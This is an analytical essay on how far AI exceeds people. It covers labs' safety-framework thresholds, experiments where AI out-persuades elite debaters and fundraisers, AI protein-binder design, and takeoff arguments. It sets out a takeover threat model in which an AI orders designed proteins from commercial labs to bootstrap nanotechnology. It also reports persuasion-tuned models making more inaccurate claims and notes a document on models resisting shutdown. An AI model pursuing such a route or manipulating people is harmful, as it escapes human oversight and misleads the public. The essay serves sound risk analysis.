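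One reply is that a gradual rise in ability can still bring a sudden change in who wins, though how sudden depends on the contest. At the pace the best chess programs improved after 2006, a program needs about 16 years to go from scoring 10% against a fixed opponent to scoring 90%. But in a match of 101 games without draws, its chance of winning the match would rise from 10% to 90% in about two years, because luck evens out over many games.

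The reply is therefore strongest for struggles made up of many separate contests. Even then, how long the change takes depends on how fast the AI is improving, so gradual progress may or may not produce a sudden crossing.

Another reply is that a plan may need several abilities. If an AI has four of the five it needs, gaining the fifth makes the whole plan possible at once, however slowly each ability developed. People would have had time to study the first four and prepare, but those four would have kept improving, and the fifth might be something nobody was testing for.

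### What the companies count

Anthropic last revised its policy in July 2026 and Google in April 2026. OpenAI's published framework dates from April 2025. They divide the dangers quite differently:

| Thresholds for | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Cyberattacks | – | 2 | 1 |
| Automated AI research | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Misaligned AI (AI with harmful goals of its own) | 1 | – | 1 |
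| Manipulation | – | – | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 6 | 7 |

An AI that could do everything on all three lists would have crossed four thresholds at Anthropic and seven at Google. Google's seven include two lower "tracked" levels, which it added in April for significant but less severe risks. The other five are "critical" levels, which Google defines as the minimum capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm.

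Google is the only one of the three with a threshold for manipulation. A model crosses it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, and severe harm could reasonably result. Google calls this threshold exploratory. Its tests include human participants, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025).

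OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its Preparedness Framework in 2025 because it didn't fit the framework's definition of severe harm, which is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company instead relies on measures such as restricting the use of its products for political campaigning.

Manipulation does appear in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with laws in California and the European Union. Its threshold for severe harm is much lower, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. But OpenAI sets no levels for manipulation and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. These choices have had little to do with whether AI is already better than people at persuasion.

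### Automated research and the choice of baseline

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research contains both alternatives and requirements that must be met together. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if progress in AI has doubled in speed and automation is plausibly a substantial cause.

Doubling the speed of progress means making two years' progress in one. If effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, it would have to grow about 81-fold in that year. Doubling each researcher's productivity wouldn't necessarily achieve that.

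In July, Anthropic clarified that its threshold isn't crossed if AI tools only keep progress at its old pace, a case its earlier wording had left open. For example, progress might have slowed to a quarter of its old pace without AI tools, while the tools made it four times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Anthropic wouldn't count this because it is trying to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. Google's lower threshold for AI research also requires progress to speed up compared with the past. OpenAI's High threshold depends on how much the AI helps researchers, so the same AI might well cross it. Anthropic concedes that its threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

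### How companies decide borderline cases

All three companies leave the final decision to people's judgment. OpenAI sets scores on automated tests that suggest a model may have crossed a threshold. An internal safety group then reviews the results, can ask for deeper studies and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leaders. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate. Google sets "alert thresholds" below its critical levels to warn that a model may reach a critical level before its next full assessment. It acknowledges that its assessments often involve some subjective analysis.

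OpenAI faced a borderline case in August 2026. A model reaches its Critical level for cyberattacks if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general goal. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached this level. On September 1, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that it had.

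Between those dates, Astra counted as having crossed the threshold under the rule "treat it as crossed unless we can rule it out", but not under the rule "wait for proof". OpenAI has used the first rule several times. It makes sense when a missed crossing would do far more damage than a false alarm, though false alarms also have drawbacks. The company's new monitoring uses about 20% more computing power, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

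Crossing a threshold doesn't have a fixed consequence either. OpenAI's 2025 framework called for halting development at the Critical level until the company had specified adequate safeguards. In August, OpenAI tightened security and paused the internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet the new requirements. Constantin reports that by then OpenAI was also rewriting the framework.

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic originally promised to pause if it couldn't put the required protections in place before reaching the next level. Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has distinguished what the company plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't commit to following those recommendations on its own.

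The writer Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI's approach covers only dangers that someone has already named and can measure. An AI could therefore be dangerous without crossing any listed threshold. Adding thresholds would help only with dangers that people anticipate.

OpenAI has since proposed more general limits. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), developers would agree on how far AI may exceed human abilities and would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. The company does not specify the limits but suggests perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as one test. Perplexity is easy to compare between models tested on the same text, but someone would still have to determine which dangerous results become possible at each score.

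## How far beyond people is AI at persuasion?

In text conversations between strangers, AI now changes more minds than champion debaters and professional fundraisers do. The size of its lead depends on whether the measure is opinion change, arguments won, later behavior, or cost per person persuaded.

### Points, wins and wrong answers

Most experiments measure opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. Participants rate how far they agree with a statement, talk to a persuader and then rate it again. Some people change their answers anyway, so a control group has a conversation about something unrelated. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' final ratings, in percentage points. An effect of 10 points could mean that everyone moved by 10, or that one person in five moved by 50.

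Researchers can also count how often AI is more persuasive than a person. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate topics such as school uniforms for about ten minutes, against either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents knew the participant's age, gender, education and politics. GPT-4 with this information was more persuasive than a person 64.4% of the time, leaving out ties. That is odds of 1.8 to 1, or about 100 Elo points. Without the information, its lead was too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers originally concluded that personal details made GPT-4 more persuasive, but in *Author Correction* (2026) they fixed a calculation error and found that this difference was not statistically significant.

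*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with human persuaders in a quiz. Quiz-takers earned money for right answers, while the human persuaders earned money for talking them into a particular answer, right or wrong. Quiz-takers went along with Claude 67.5% of the time and with the humans 59.9% of the time.

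Claude's lead over human persuaders looks larger when measured against a control group. When the persuader argued for a wrong answer, quiz-takers chose it 46% of the time with Claude and 35% with a person, which makes Claude look 1.3 times as persuasive. But people who took the quiz alone got 30% of the answers wrong. Compared with them, Claude lowered accuracy by 15 percentage points and human persuaders lowered it by 8, so Claude's effect was almost twice as large.

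### Champion debaters and professional canvassers

Early comparisons differed on whether AI was more persuasive than people, and *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) attributed much of the disagreement to differences in context. Few of the human persuaders in these studies were experts.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited much stronger opponents for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. AI models (including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) and several groups of people tried to persuade British adults on ten policy questions, in text chats that typically lasted 14 minutes.

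| Persuader | Effect in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Canvassers from a fundraising firm | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| 43 of these debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The debaters chose the ten questions themselves, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During the coaching, they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Their improvement after it was small enough to be due to chance. Of the 275 people in the first two studies, the best had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, 4 points below AI's in those studies.

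AI's lead over the best person falls short of the "twice the gap" in the AI Futures Project's definition of superintelligence. The best person was 3 points ahead of the average canvasser, and AI was 4 points ahead of the best person, so AI's lead was about 1.3 times the 3-point gap. AI would need an effect of roughly 16 points to meet the definition. Standard deviations don't work as a unit here because the researchers couldn't detect real differences in skill among the debaters. Dividing AI's lead by a spread close to zero would give a huge number that means very little.

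### From opinions to actions

People can agree with a cause without acting on it. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Across two experiments with 14,779 people, a conversation with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points.

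The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not gain the most signatures. In the second experiment, giving people facts about the issue was the best of eight strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures. Opinions changed mostly among people who didn't yet support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. So a change in opinion doesn't translate into action at a fixed rate.

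The petition experiments had no human persuaders, but the 2026 study of experts compared AI with people on a real decision. The people were canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity Save the Children. Participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6p and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3p, or 3.2 times as much. The difference of 14.7p is uncertain, since it was 10.8p in the version of the paper that Import AI (2026) quoted in June. When the researchers offered the same participants a new £1 about four and a half months later, they could not detect either effect.

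### One result, several gaps

Among people who opposed a policy at the start, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 34% after talking to the most successful human group. To compare costs, suppose a human persuader earns £30 an hour, the debaters' basic pay. A 14-minute conversation would then cost £7, while an AI conversation might cost 10p. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) reports a cost of about 5 US cents per conversation with an older model that wrote less. Finding someone willing to talk brought the total to between $2.39 and $3.68, so £3 is a reasonable figure for recruitment.

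| Unit | AI | People | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents won over | 48% | 34% | 14 points, or 1.4 times |
| Opponents won over for £1,000, without recruitment | 4,800 | 49 | 99 times |
| Opponents won over for £1,000, with recruitment | 155 | 34 | 4.6 times |

All three rows describe the same conversations. AI is only somewhat more persuasive than people in each conversation but far cheaper, and most of that price advantage disappears once both have to pay to find an audience. The counts are also too high, because some opponents would have changed their answers without persuasion.

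The gap also changes over time. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later. Among those who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. AI's lead therefore shrank from 5.6 points to 1.5, but the ratio of AI's effect to the human effect grew from 1.8 to almost 5. The second ratio is very unreliable because the remaining human effect was indistinguishable from zero.

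### What makes an AI more persuasive?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues. The experiments separated the effect of compute from that of post-training, the training a model gets after it has learned to predict text.

| Change | Points gained |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much training compute | 1.6 |
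| A newer version of GPT-4o with different post-training | 3.5 |
| Choosing the reply that a second model predicts will persuade best (open models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the AI to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Giving the AI personal information about the listener | 0.4 |

If a tenfold increase in compute adds 1.6 points, AI's 4.6-point lead over the elite debaters corresponds to almost three orders of magnitude of compute. That conversion is shaky because, among models post-trained by their own developers, more compute added only 0.3 points, which could easily be chance. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), however, reports that more capable models are considerably more persuasive. The two findings are compatible because capability includes the results of post-training.

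Persuasion training doesn't require a large model. Choosing among candidate replies raised the persuasive effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to 9, matching a 2024 version of GPT-4o.

The most persuasive settings also made the AI less accurate. Telling the newer GPT-4o to use facts lowered the share of its claims that were accurate from 78% to 62%. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would have an effect of 15.9 points, with 30% of its claims inaccurate. But telling a model to invent information didn't make it more persuasive, so the errors were probably a side effect of making more claims.

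The later contest with experts also suggests that AI's advantage comes from quantity. AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. AI's lead in text is real, since no person can type that fast, but it might not carry over to spoken conversation, where both sides talk at about the same speed.

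### Is there a ceiling close to human skill?

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others "to act against their own self-interest", a phrase a reader quotes on AI Snake Oil. They predict the same for forecasting. Most of these experiments don't test the persuasion prediction, because people sacrifice nothing by changing their minds about a policy in a survey.

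Two of the experiments come close to testing the prediction. In one, quiz-takers lost money when Claude talked them into a wrong answer, but they didn't know it was wrong, and the human persuaders were not experts. The charity experiment used professionals, and donors knew what they were giving up, but they risked at most £1 and may have been glad to help. AI did better than people in both experiments, so the prediction looks doubtful for small sacrifices, but nobody has tested it for large ones.

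The LessWrong essay *AI is not normal technology* (2026) argues that events are already refuting the prediction. It cites the GPT-4 debates, along with suicides and an attempted assassination that followed conversations with chatbots. The debates didn't involve persuading anyone to act against their interests. The other cases are serious, but they don't show how much the chatbot contributed or whether a person in its place would have had less influence.

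In a short text chat, AI may be close to the limit of what it can gain by making more claims. Tripling the number of claims, from 12 to 37, increased persuasion by 4.2 points. But the AI's six or seven replies already came to about 1,900 words, which take roughly eight minutes to read at 240 words a minute. If their length tripled again, they would take about 24 minutes to read, longer than the whole conversation. Further progress would have to come from choosing better arguments.

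The ceiling on persuasion probably also depends on the subject. According to the *Peer Review File* for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, conversations with AI during the 2024 US presidential election moved opinions by only two or three points. Voters had already heard far more about the candidates than about the typical policy question.

### Could long relationships, scale and low cost remove the ceiling?

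A limit on what one conversation can do might matter little if an AI talks to the same person every day. Chen and colleagues expect chatbots to become more persuasive as users come to trust them and form attachments to them, but the little evidence on repeated contact suggests that they become less persuasive. In the quiz experiment, Claude started about 13 points ahead of human persuaders, but its success rate fell by about one point with each question. After quiz-takers saw through one of its wrong answers, they followed its advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%, whereas human persuaders had no such drop.

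However, a ten-question quiz is a poor model of a friendship. Claude had to argue for the wrong answer about half the time, and the quiz-takers could often tell, but an AI companion that misled its user once in a year of good advice might keep that person's trust.

Whether AI persuades voters more cheaply than advertising depends on how much of each method's experimental effect carries over to real life. Chen and colleagues estimated that AI would cost a political campaign $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for video advertisements. They assumed that advertisements keep only 1% of their experimental effect in real life, while AI conversations keep all of theirs. The median expert they consulted put the figure for advertisements at 14%, which would lower the cost of advertisements to about $7 per persuaded voter and make AI more expensive.

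Newer models have a larger effect per person. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that chatbots had 1.5 times the effect of a short campaign video about immigration, whereas Chen and colleagues had found no advantage for AI. But chatbots can only persuade people who talk to them. When Chen and colleagues advertised paid and unpaid conversations on Meta's platforms, few of the people who saw the ads took part.

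Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, some of them about politics. A company that already runs a popular chatbot could make it favor one side and reach these users at almost no extra cost, while a campaign that had to buy each conversation could never afford to reach so many voters. Even a lasting effect of one or two points could then decide a close election.

### Which thresholds has AI crossed?

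| Threshold | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Changes opinions more than elite debaters and professional canvassers do, in short text chats | Crossed |
| Raises more in small donations than professional fundraisers, in short text chats | Crossed |
| Still has a larger effect than people months later | Crossed for opinions, not shown for donations |
| Beats expert persuaders in speech or face to face | Not tested |
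| Beats experts at winning large donations or changing votes | Not tested |
| Beats a person whom the listener already knows and trusts | Not tested |
| Gains influence over months of regular contact | Not tested |

"Not tested" means not tested in the experiments described here. Hackenburg and colleagues note that salespeople, negotiators and politicians might do better than the people they recruited. People might also do better in speech, which would slow AI down and make rapport matter more, but the researchers cite studies in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) points out that earlier work also had a narrow scope, mostly testing American and British participants on public policy.

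None of these results establishes that a model has crossed Google's manipulation threshold, which applies to high-stakes situations. They are even further from establishing that a model has Bostrom's social manipulation superpower, because the participants heard only one side and no rival AI argued against it.

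## How far beyond people is AI at designing molecules?

"Molecular design" covers at least four abilities: predicting a protein's shape, designing a protein that attaches to a chosen target, designing one that does a useful job, and building new kinds of molecular machine. AI predicts many protein shapes about as accurately as experiments can measure them, and it designs proteins that attach to most of the targets people have tried. It has had some success designing proteins that do useful jobs, but nobody has shown that it can design a molecular factory.

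### Predicting a protein's shape

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein can do. Every two years since 1994, research teams in the CASP contest have tried to predict protein shapes that laboratories had measured but not yet published.

The main CASP score, GDT, runs from 0 to 100. It is the average of the percentages of amino acids that a prediction places within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). For example, a prediction that places 60%, 85%, 95% and 100% of them within those distances scores 85.

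From 2006 to 2016, the best team typically scored about 40 or less on the hardest proteins. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold scored almost 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 scored 87 in 2020. AlphaFold 2's median across all proteins was 92.4, and the organizers regard about 90 as comparable to a laboratory measurement. Above that level, differences in score mean little because laboratory measurements also contain errors. The scores also don't compare AI with unaided people, since AlphaFold's rivals were research groups with their own software.

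### Why hit rates belong on a logarithmic scale

Designing a binder, a protein that attaches to a target, is the reverse problem. The designer chooses a shape that fits the target and then looks for a sequence of amino acids that folds into that shape. A chain of 80 amino acids has about 10^104 possible sequences. The usual measure of success is the hit rate, the share of tested designs that bind in the laboratory.

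Early computational projects tested 10,000 to 100,000 designs to find binders, according to Shanehsazzadeh (2026), in *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*, a technical report from Anthropic. Recent ones test tens to hundreds. If every design has the same chance of success, the hit rate determines the amount of laboratory work:

| Hit rate | Tests per binder found | Tests for a 95% chance of at least one |
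|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 10,000 | About 30,000 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| 1% | 100 | 299 |
| 10% | 10 | 29 |
| 27% | 3.7 | 10 |

Raising the hit rate from 0.01% to 10% adds about ten percentage points and cuts the average number of tests needed to find a binder from 10,000 to 10. Raising it from 10% to 100% adds 90 points but cuts the number of tests only from 10 to 1. A percentage scale therefore makes the improvement that saves more tests look smaller. On a logarithmic scale, the first improvement is three orders of magnitude and the second is one.

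Chai Discovery's *Zero-shot antibody design in a 24-well plate* (2025) reports a 16% hit rate for new antibodies, the immune system's own binders. That is more than 100 times the rate of earlier computational methods. The gain is about 16 percentage points on a linear chart and more than two orders of magnitude on a logarithmic one.

A hit rate can't exceed 100%, even when plotted on a logarithmic scale, so a method with a 27% hit rate can improve less than fourfold. Further progress would have to show up as tighter binding or success on harder targets.

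### What GPT-6 and Claude achieved

Until recently, the AI designers were specialized models that handle only molecules. One of them, RFdiffusion, had a hit rate of 19% in its original paper. *Latent-X* (2025) reports rates of 10% to 64% for small binders, depending on the target.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* described proteins that general-purpose models designed using reasoning and ordinary code. GPT-6.2 designed the three-dimensional structures of small binders for five targets. The company Onava tested 322 designs, and 35 of them (10.9%) bound. Eighteen of the 35 were for one target and only one was for another, according to oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026).

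凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) contrasts the 10.9% with RFdiffusion's 19%. The two figures come from different experiments, so they don't give a reliable ratio. GPT-6.2 also relied on specialized models to supply the amino-acid sequences and select which designs to test. In a second experiment, the models had the easier task of rewriting the binding loops of six existing small antibody fragments rather than starting from scratch, and 70% of the 182 new versions bound.

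In Anthropic's own test, published in August, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview ran the specialized design tools themselves, choosing where on each target to bind and which candidates to submit. Of the 1,320 designs, 354 (27%) bound. Results ranged from 72 of 90 designs for TREM2, a receptor on immune cells, to 0 of 90 for maltose-binding protein, whose smooth surface gives a binder little to hold.

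If each design had a 27% chance of binding, the chance of 90 failures in a row would be less than one in a trillion. So the table above is too optimistic for difficult targets, where ordering more designs of the same kind may never produce a binder.

The hit rate also depends on how tightly a protein must bind to count. Laboratories express this as the concentration of target at which half of the binding sites are occupied, usually in nanomolar (nM). A lower number means tighter binding. Shanehsazzadeh's data give these rates for the same 1,320 designs:

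| Required strength | Designs that qualify | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any confirmed binding | 354 | 27% |
| Below 100 nM | 194 | 15% |
| Below 10 nM | 90 | 7% |
| Below 1 nM | 42 | 3% |

Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) uses "high-affinity" only for binders below 10 nM. Only about one design in 15 met that standard for the kind of binding that medicines generally need.

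### Which people should AI be compared with?

The useful comparison is between an AI with design software and experts with design software, because no protein designer works without it. *Crowdsourced Protein Design* describes a 2024 contest to bind EGFR, a protein involved in cancer, in which entrants used whatever software they liked. They submitted more than 1,800 designs, and the organizers tested 601. A chemist with only a pencil would almost certainly fail to design a working binder, so comparing AI with that chemist would make its lead practically infinite.

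In an open contest to design molecules that bind RBX1, a protein that helps cells dispose of other proteins, 9 of 245 entries succeeded, compared with 28 of Claude's 90 designs. Claude's hit rate was 8.5 times that of the contest entries, and its odds of success were 12 times theirs. Claude's tightest binder measured 3.9 nM. The winning entry measured 25.7 nM during the contest but 45 nM when the laboratory remade it and tested it alongside Claude's designs, so Claude's best design bound about 7 or 12 times as tightly, depending on which measurement is used.

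Hit rate and binding strength can also lead to very different estimates of the gap. Against the enzyme 15-PGDH, only 1 of Claude's 30 designs bound, but it bound about 50 times as tightly as the best contest entry, according to Adaptyv Bio, which ran the contests and tested Claude's designs. On a protein from the Nipah virus, Claude's hit rate was twice that of the entrants, but none of its designs bound more tightly than the best entry.

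In *Has Anthropic solved the peptide-binder design problem?*, the biologist Claus Wilke (2026) asks how Claude could beat human experts who used the same kinds of tools. He doubts that extra computing power explains it, but suggests that newer tools, published results for the same targets, or luck might. Claude was given a reading list that included reports or results from four of the six contests, and 16,000 words of instructions, which Wilke compares to a PhD thesis on protein design. The human entrants included amateurs. The contests therefore measured the gap between a well-briefed AI and entrants of mixed skill. The gap between that AI and a leading expert with the same briefing is probably narrower.

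Other comparisons show a smaller lead or none. In an earlier event on TREM2, AI agents succeeded with 12 of 35 designs (34%) and human designers with 25 of 65 (38%), according to thenote.app's *Claude-Enabled Protein Binder Design Shows Progress, but TREM2 Results Need Context*. Those rates are too close to tell which group did better. Anthropic says a success rate of 10% to 15% is typical for design projects today, and Claude's overall rate is roughly double that.

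A fairer test would give experts and AI the same targets, tools and budget. *Benchmarking and behavioral characterization of LLM agents for protein design* (Kim and Romero, 2026) presents 76 design tasks with human baselines, which could help. It is already clearer that AI saves labor than that it is more skilled than experts. After receiving its instructions, Claude worked on 14 targets at once for 48 hours without further scientific guidance, whereas a specialist often needs days or weeks per target to run the same kind of software.

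### A protein that binds may still be useless

A medicine must bind the right target and little else, survive in the body, have the intended effect and be safe. Suppose 10% of designs bind, 20% of the binders are stable and selective enough, and 10% of those do the intended job in cells. Then one design in 500 succeeds. Doubling the binding rate would raise this to one in 250, and even if every design bound, only one in 50 would succeed.

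Some AI-designed proteins have passed later tests. Latent Labs' *Drug-like antibodies with low immunogenicity in human panels designed with Latent-X2* (2025) reports finding antibodies against 9 of 18 targets by testing 4 to 24 designs of each type per target. In laboratory tests with samples from human donors, the antibodies were found unlikely to provoke a strong immune reaction. MIT Jameel Clinic's *Introducing BoltzGen* describes tests on targets unlike those with known binding partners, including checks that designs worked in living cells.

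OpenAI and Retro Biosciences used a specialized model to redesign natural proteins that turn ordinary cells into stem cells. oskarpearson reports in *OpenAI and Retro Biosciences Develop AI Model That Achieves 50x Improvement* that the new versions raised the markers of this change more than 50-fold compared with the natural ones. This is good evidence of useful function, though the team started from proteins that already worked, and a 50-fold rise in a marker doesn't make a treatment 50 times better. OpenAI warns that computer-based tests of protein models are often of limited value, because a better score may not mean a more useful protein.

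A hit rate for binding, a reduction in immune reactions and a rise in cell markers have no common unit, so these results can't be combined into one figure for how good AI is at designing useful proteins.

### Yudkowsky's route from proteins to nanotechnology

Eliezer Yudkowsky has long argued that a superintelligence could get from protein design to advanced nanotechnology quickly. Every living cell contains ribosomes, molecular machines that build proteins from instructions, so molecular factories are possible. But evolution was limited to materials it could reach through small changes. The forces that hold a folded protein in shape are much weaker than the bonds between atoms in diamond. An intelligent designer might therefore build machines far tougher and more capable than living cells.

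In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky sketches how an AI might start building machines without special equipment. It would design proteins, have a commercial laboratory make them, and use them as a simple first factory to build better machines from stronger materials. If the AI could calculate in advance what each stage would do, it could skip most of the trial and error that slows human engineers.

AlphaFold 2 could predict how proteins fold after a few weeks of training on hardware equivalent to 100 to 200 graphics processors. Yudkowsky adds that critics once doubted whether even a superintelligence could do this without planet-sized computers. A problem therefore doesn't necessarily need enormous computing power just because simulating the physics directly would.

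AlphaFold 2 also learned from about 170,000 protein structures that experimenters had spent decades measuring. Nobody has a comparable collection for diamond-like machines.

### Sparse data, costly simulations and slow experiments

The pseudonymous physicist titotal investigated Yudkowsky's scenario in the 2023 essay *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots: deadly or dead-end?* Few groups had tried to build diamond-like structures atom by atom, and most of their work was simulation. Experimenters had moved single silicon atoms with a microscope tip, which is very far from making a working part, let alone a factory.

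The computing power needed to simulate a molecule grows quickly with the molecule's size. In density functional theory, a standard method for calculating how atoms and electrons behave, it typically grows with the cube of the number of atoms, so a thousand times as much computing power handles only ten times as many atoms. Exact methods scale even worse. If each additional electron doubled the computation required, a thousand times as much computing power would allow only about ten more electrons.

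The methods that need less computation can also be wrong. In an online debate, an entrepreneur trying to build this kind of nanotechnology pointed out that standard versions of density functional theory miss the weak attractions between nearby molecules, which matter in nearly every efficient design. Simulations of diamond-building reactions had given very precise predictions that failed in the laboratory. Chemists have corrections for these attractions, but they need experiments to learn where the corrections are reliable.

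Reading more papers might not fill the gap, because some published results are wrong and an AI without a laboratory couldn't easily tell which. Protein designers have the great advantage of being able to test their designs quickly. Chai Discovery went from designs to laboratory results in under two weeks, using methods that many companies offer. But the entrepreneur said no laboratory was equipped for the diamond experiments and preparing one would take years.

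### Could thinking replace most of the experiments?

Defenders of Yudkowsky's argument reply that a superintelligence wouldn't have to simulate everything. It could find patterns in existing data that people have missed, invent faster approximations, or keep to designs whose behavior is easy to predict. Where it was unsure, it could leave large safety margins or ask a laboratory for the few measurements that would help most. Chemists already have fast approximations learned from data, and one trained on simulated crystals also worked well for liquids and gases.

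One participant in the debate imagined 10,000 of the best engineers thinking for a billion years with limited computing power and almost no experiments, and gave them perhaps a 40% chance of developing the technology. The entrepreneur answered that no amount of thought would tell them how many fingers he was holding up behind his back.

The comparison to a stranger's fingers is unfair, because known physical laws constrain how atoms behave but can't be used to work out what a stranger's hand is doing. But the laws help only as far as someone can calculate their consequences. The two sides disagree about how many facts a designer would need that can't be calculated or found in existing data, and neither has an estimate.

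Suppose a machine needs 20 new parts and each design has a 27% chance of working. The chance that all 20 work on the first try is about one in 240 billion. If the designer can test 20 designs for each part, 400 in total, the chance of finding a working version of every part is 96%. The parts would still have to work together, but a few hundred tests would make the plan plausible. An AI that could use existing protein laboratories would therefore be in a much stronger position than one that had to invent diamond machinery by thought alone.

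Protein designers have made cages, fibres and crystals that assemble themselves, and a COVID-19 vaccine approved in South Korea in 2022 uses a designed particle. These structures don't manufacture other machines, and a better hit rate for binders doesn't indicate how far we are from designing one that does. The steps also don't have to come in a fixed order. OpenAI's general-purpose models can design binders but are still weak at predicting a whole protein's structure from its sequence, a problem that AlphaFold had largely solved six years earlier.

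## Can a small gain in intelligence cause a sudden jump?

A takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond humans. "Foom" is a nickname for a takeoff that lasts only days to months, usually because an AI keeps improving itself. But according to part of the argument for foom, even without self-improvement, a modest change in an AI system could enormously change what it achieves.

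A small gain in intelligence can cause a sudden jump only if there is a threshold at which a little more ability makes a vast difference to results, and AI has not yet crossed it. AI just below the threshold must also have fairly small effects, because if it had already transformed the economy, crossing the threshold would change much less. Most of the dispute is about whether AI just below the threshold would have such small effects.

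### A reactor just past its threshold

Yudkowsky and Soares compare intelligence to a nuclear reactor in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online supplement to their book. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split more atoms. The multiplication factor is the average number of neutrons in the next round for each neutron in this one. A reaction that starts with a million neutrons develops like this:

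| Rounds | Factor of 0.999 | Factor of 1.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 368,000 neutrons | 2.7 million |
| 10,000 | 45 | 22 billion |
| 20,000 | Almost certainly none | 480 trillion |

Adding a little uranium raises the factor smoothly from just below 1 to just above it. Individual neutrons behave as before, but the reaction now grows instead of dying out.

Growth past the threshold can still be slow. Its speed depends on how far the factor is above 1 and how long each round takes. The first nuclear reactor, in Chicago in 1942, ran at a factor of about 1.0006, and its power doubled roughly every two minutes, slowly enough for its operators to shut it down.

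The jump also depends on a feedback loop in which each improvement helps produce the next, as would happen if AI improved AI. Without self-improvement, supporters of the argument need another reason to expect a jump, and they usually cite human evolution.

### Three or four times the brain

Human and chimpanzee brains have the same main parts, including a visual cortex, an amygdala and a hippocampus. Humans have a more developed prefrontal cortex and some different wiring, but no extra part for engineering. According to *If Anyone Builds It*, the main anatomical difference is that human brains are three or four times as large. Our ancestors' brains grew gradually, yet humans have traveled to the moon and chimpanzees haven't made it even partway.

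A larger brain doesn't always cause such a jump. A chimpanzee's brain is about four times as large as a rhesus monkey's, but that difference had no comparable effect on the world. If there is a threshold, size alone doesn't reveal where it is. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this, and think AI might cross the threshold with one more three- or fourfold increase in model size, or might need a new design and a decade of research.

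AI models have already grown by far more than the three- or fourfold difference in brain size between chimpanzees and humans. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and GPT-4 has about 1.8 trillion by an unofficial estimate. That 1,200-fold increase is equivalent to five or six successive steps from chimpanzee to human. The models improved greatly, but no single step separated them from their predecessors as humans are separated from chimpanzees. Parameters and brain size may not be comparable, but in that case the difference in brain size is weak evidence about AI.

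### Evolution was not selecting for technology

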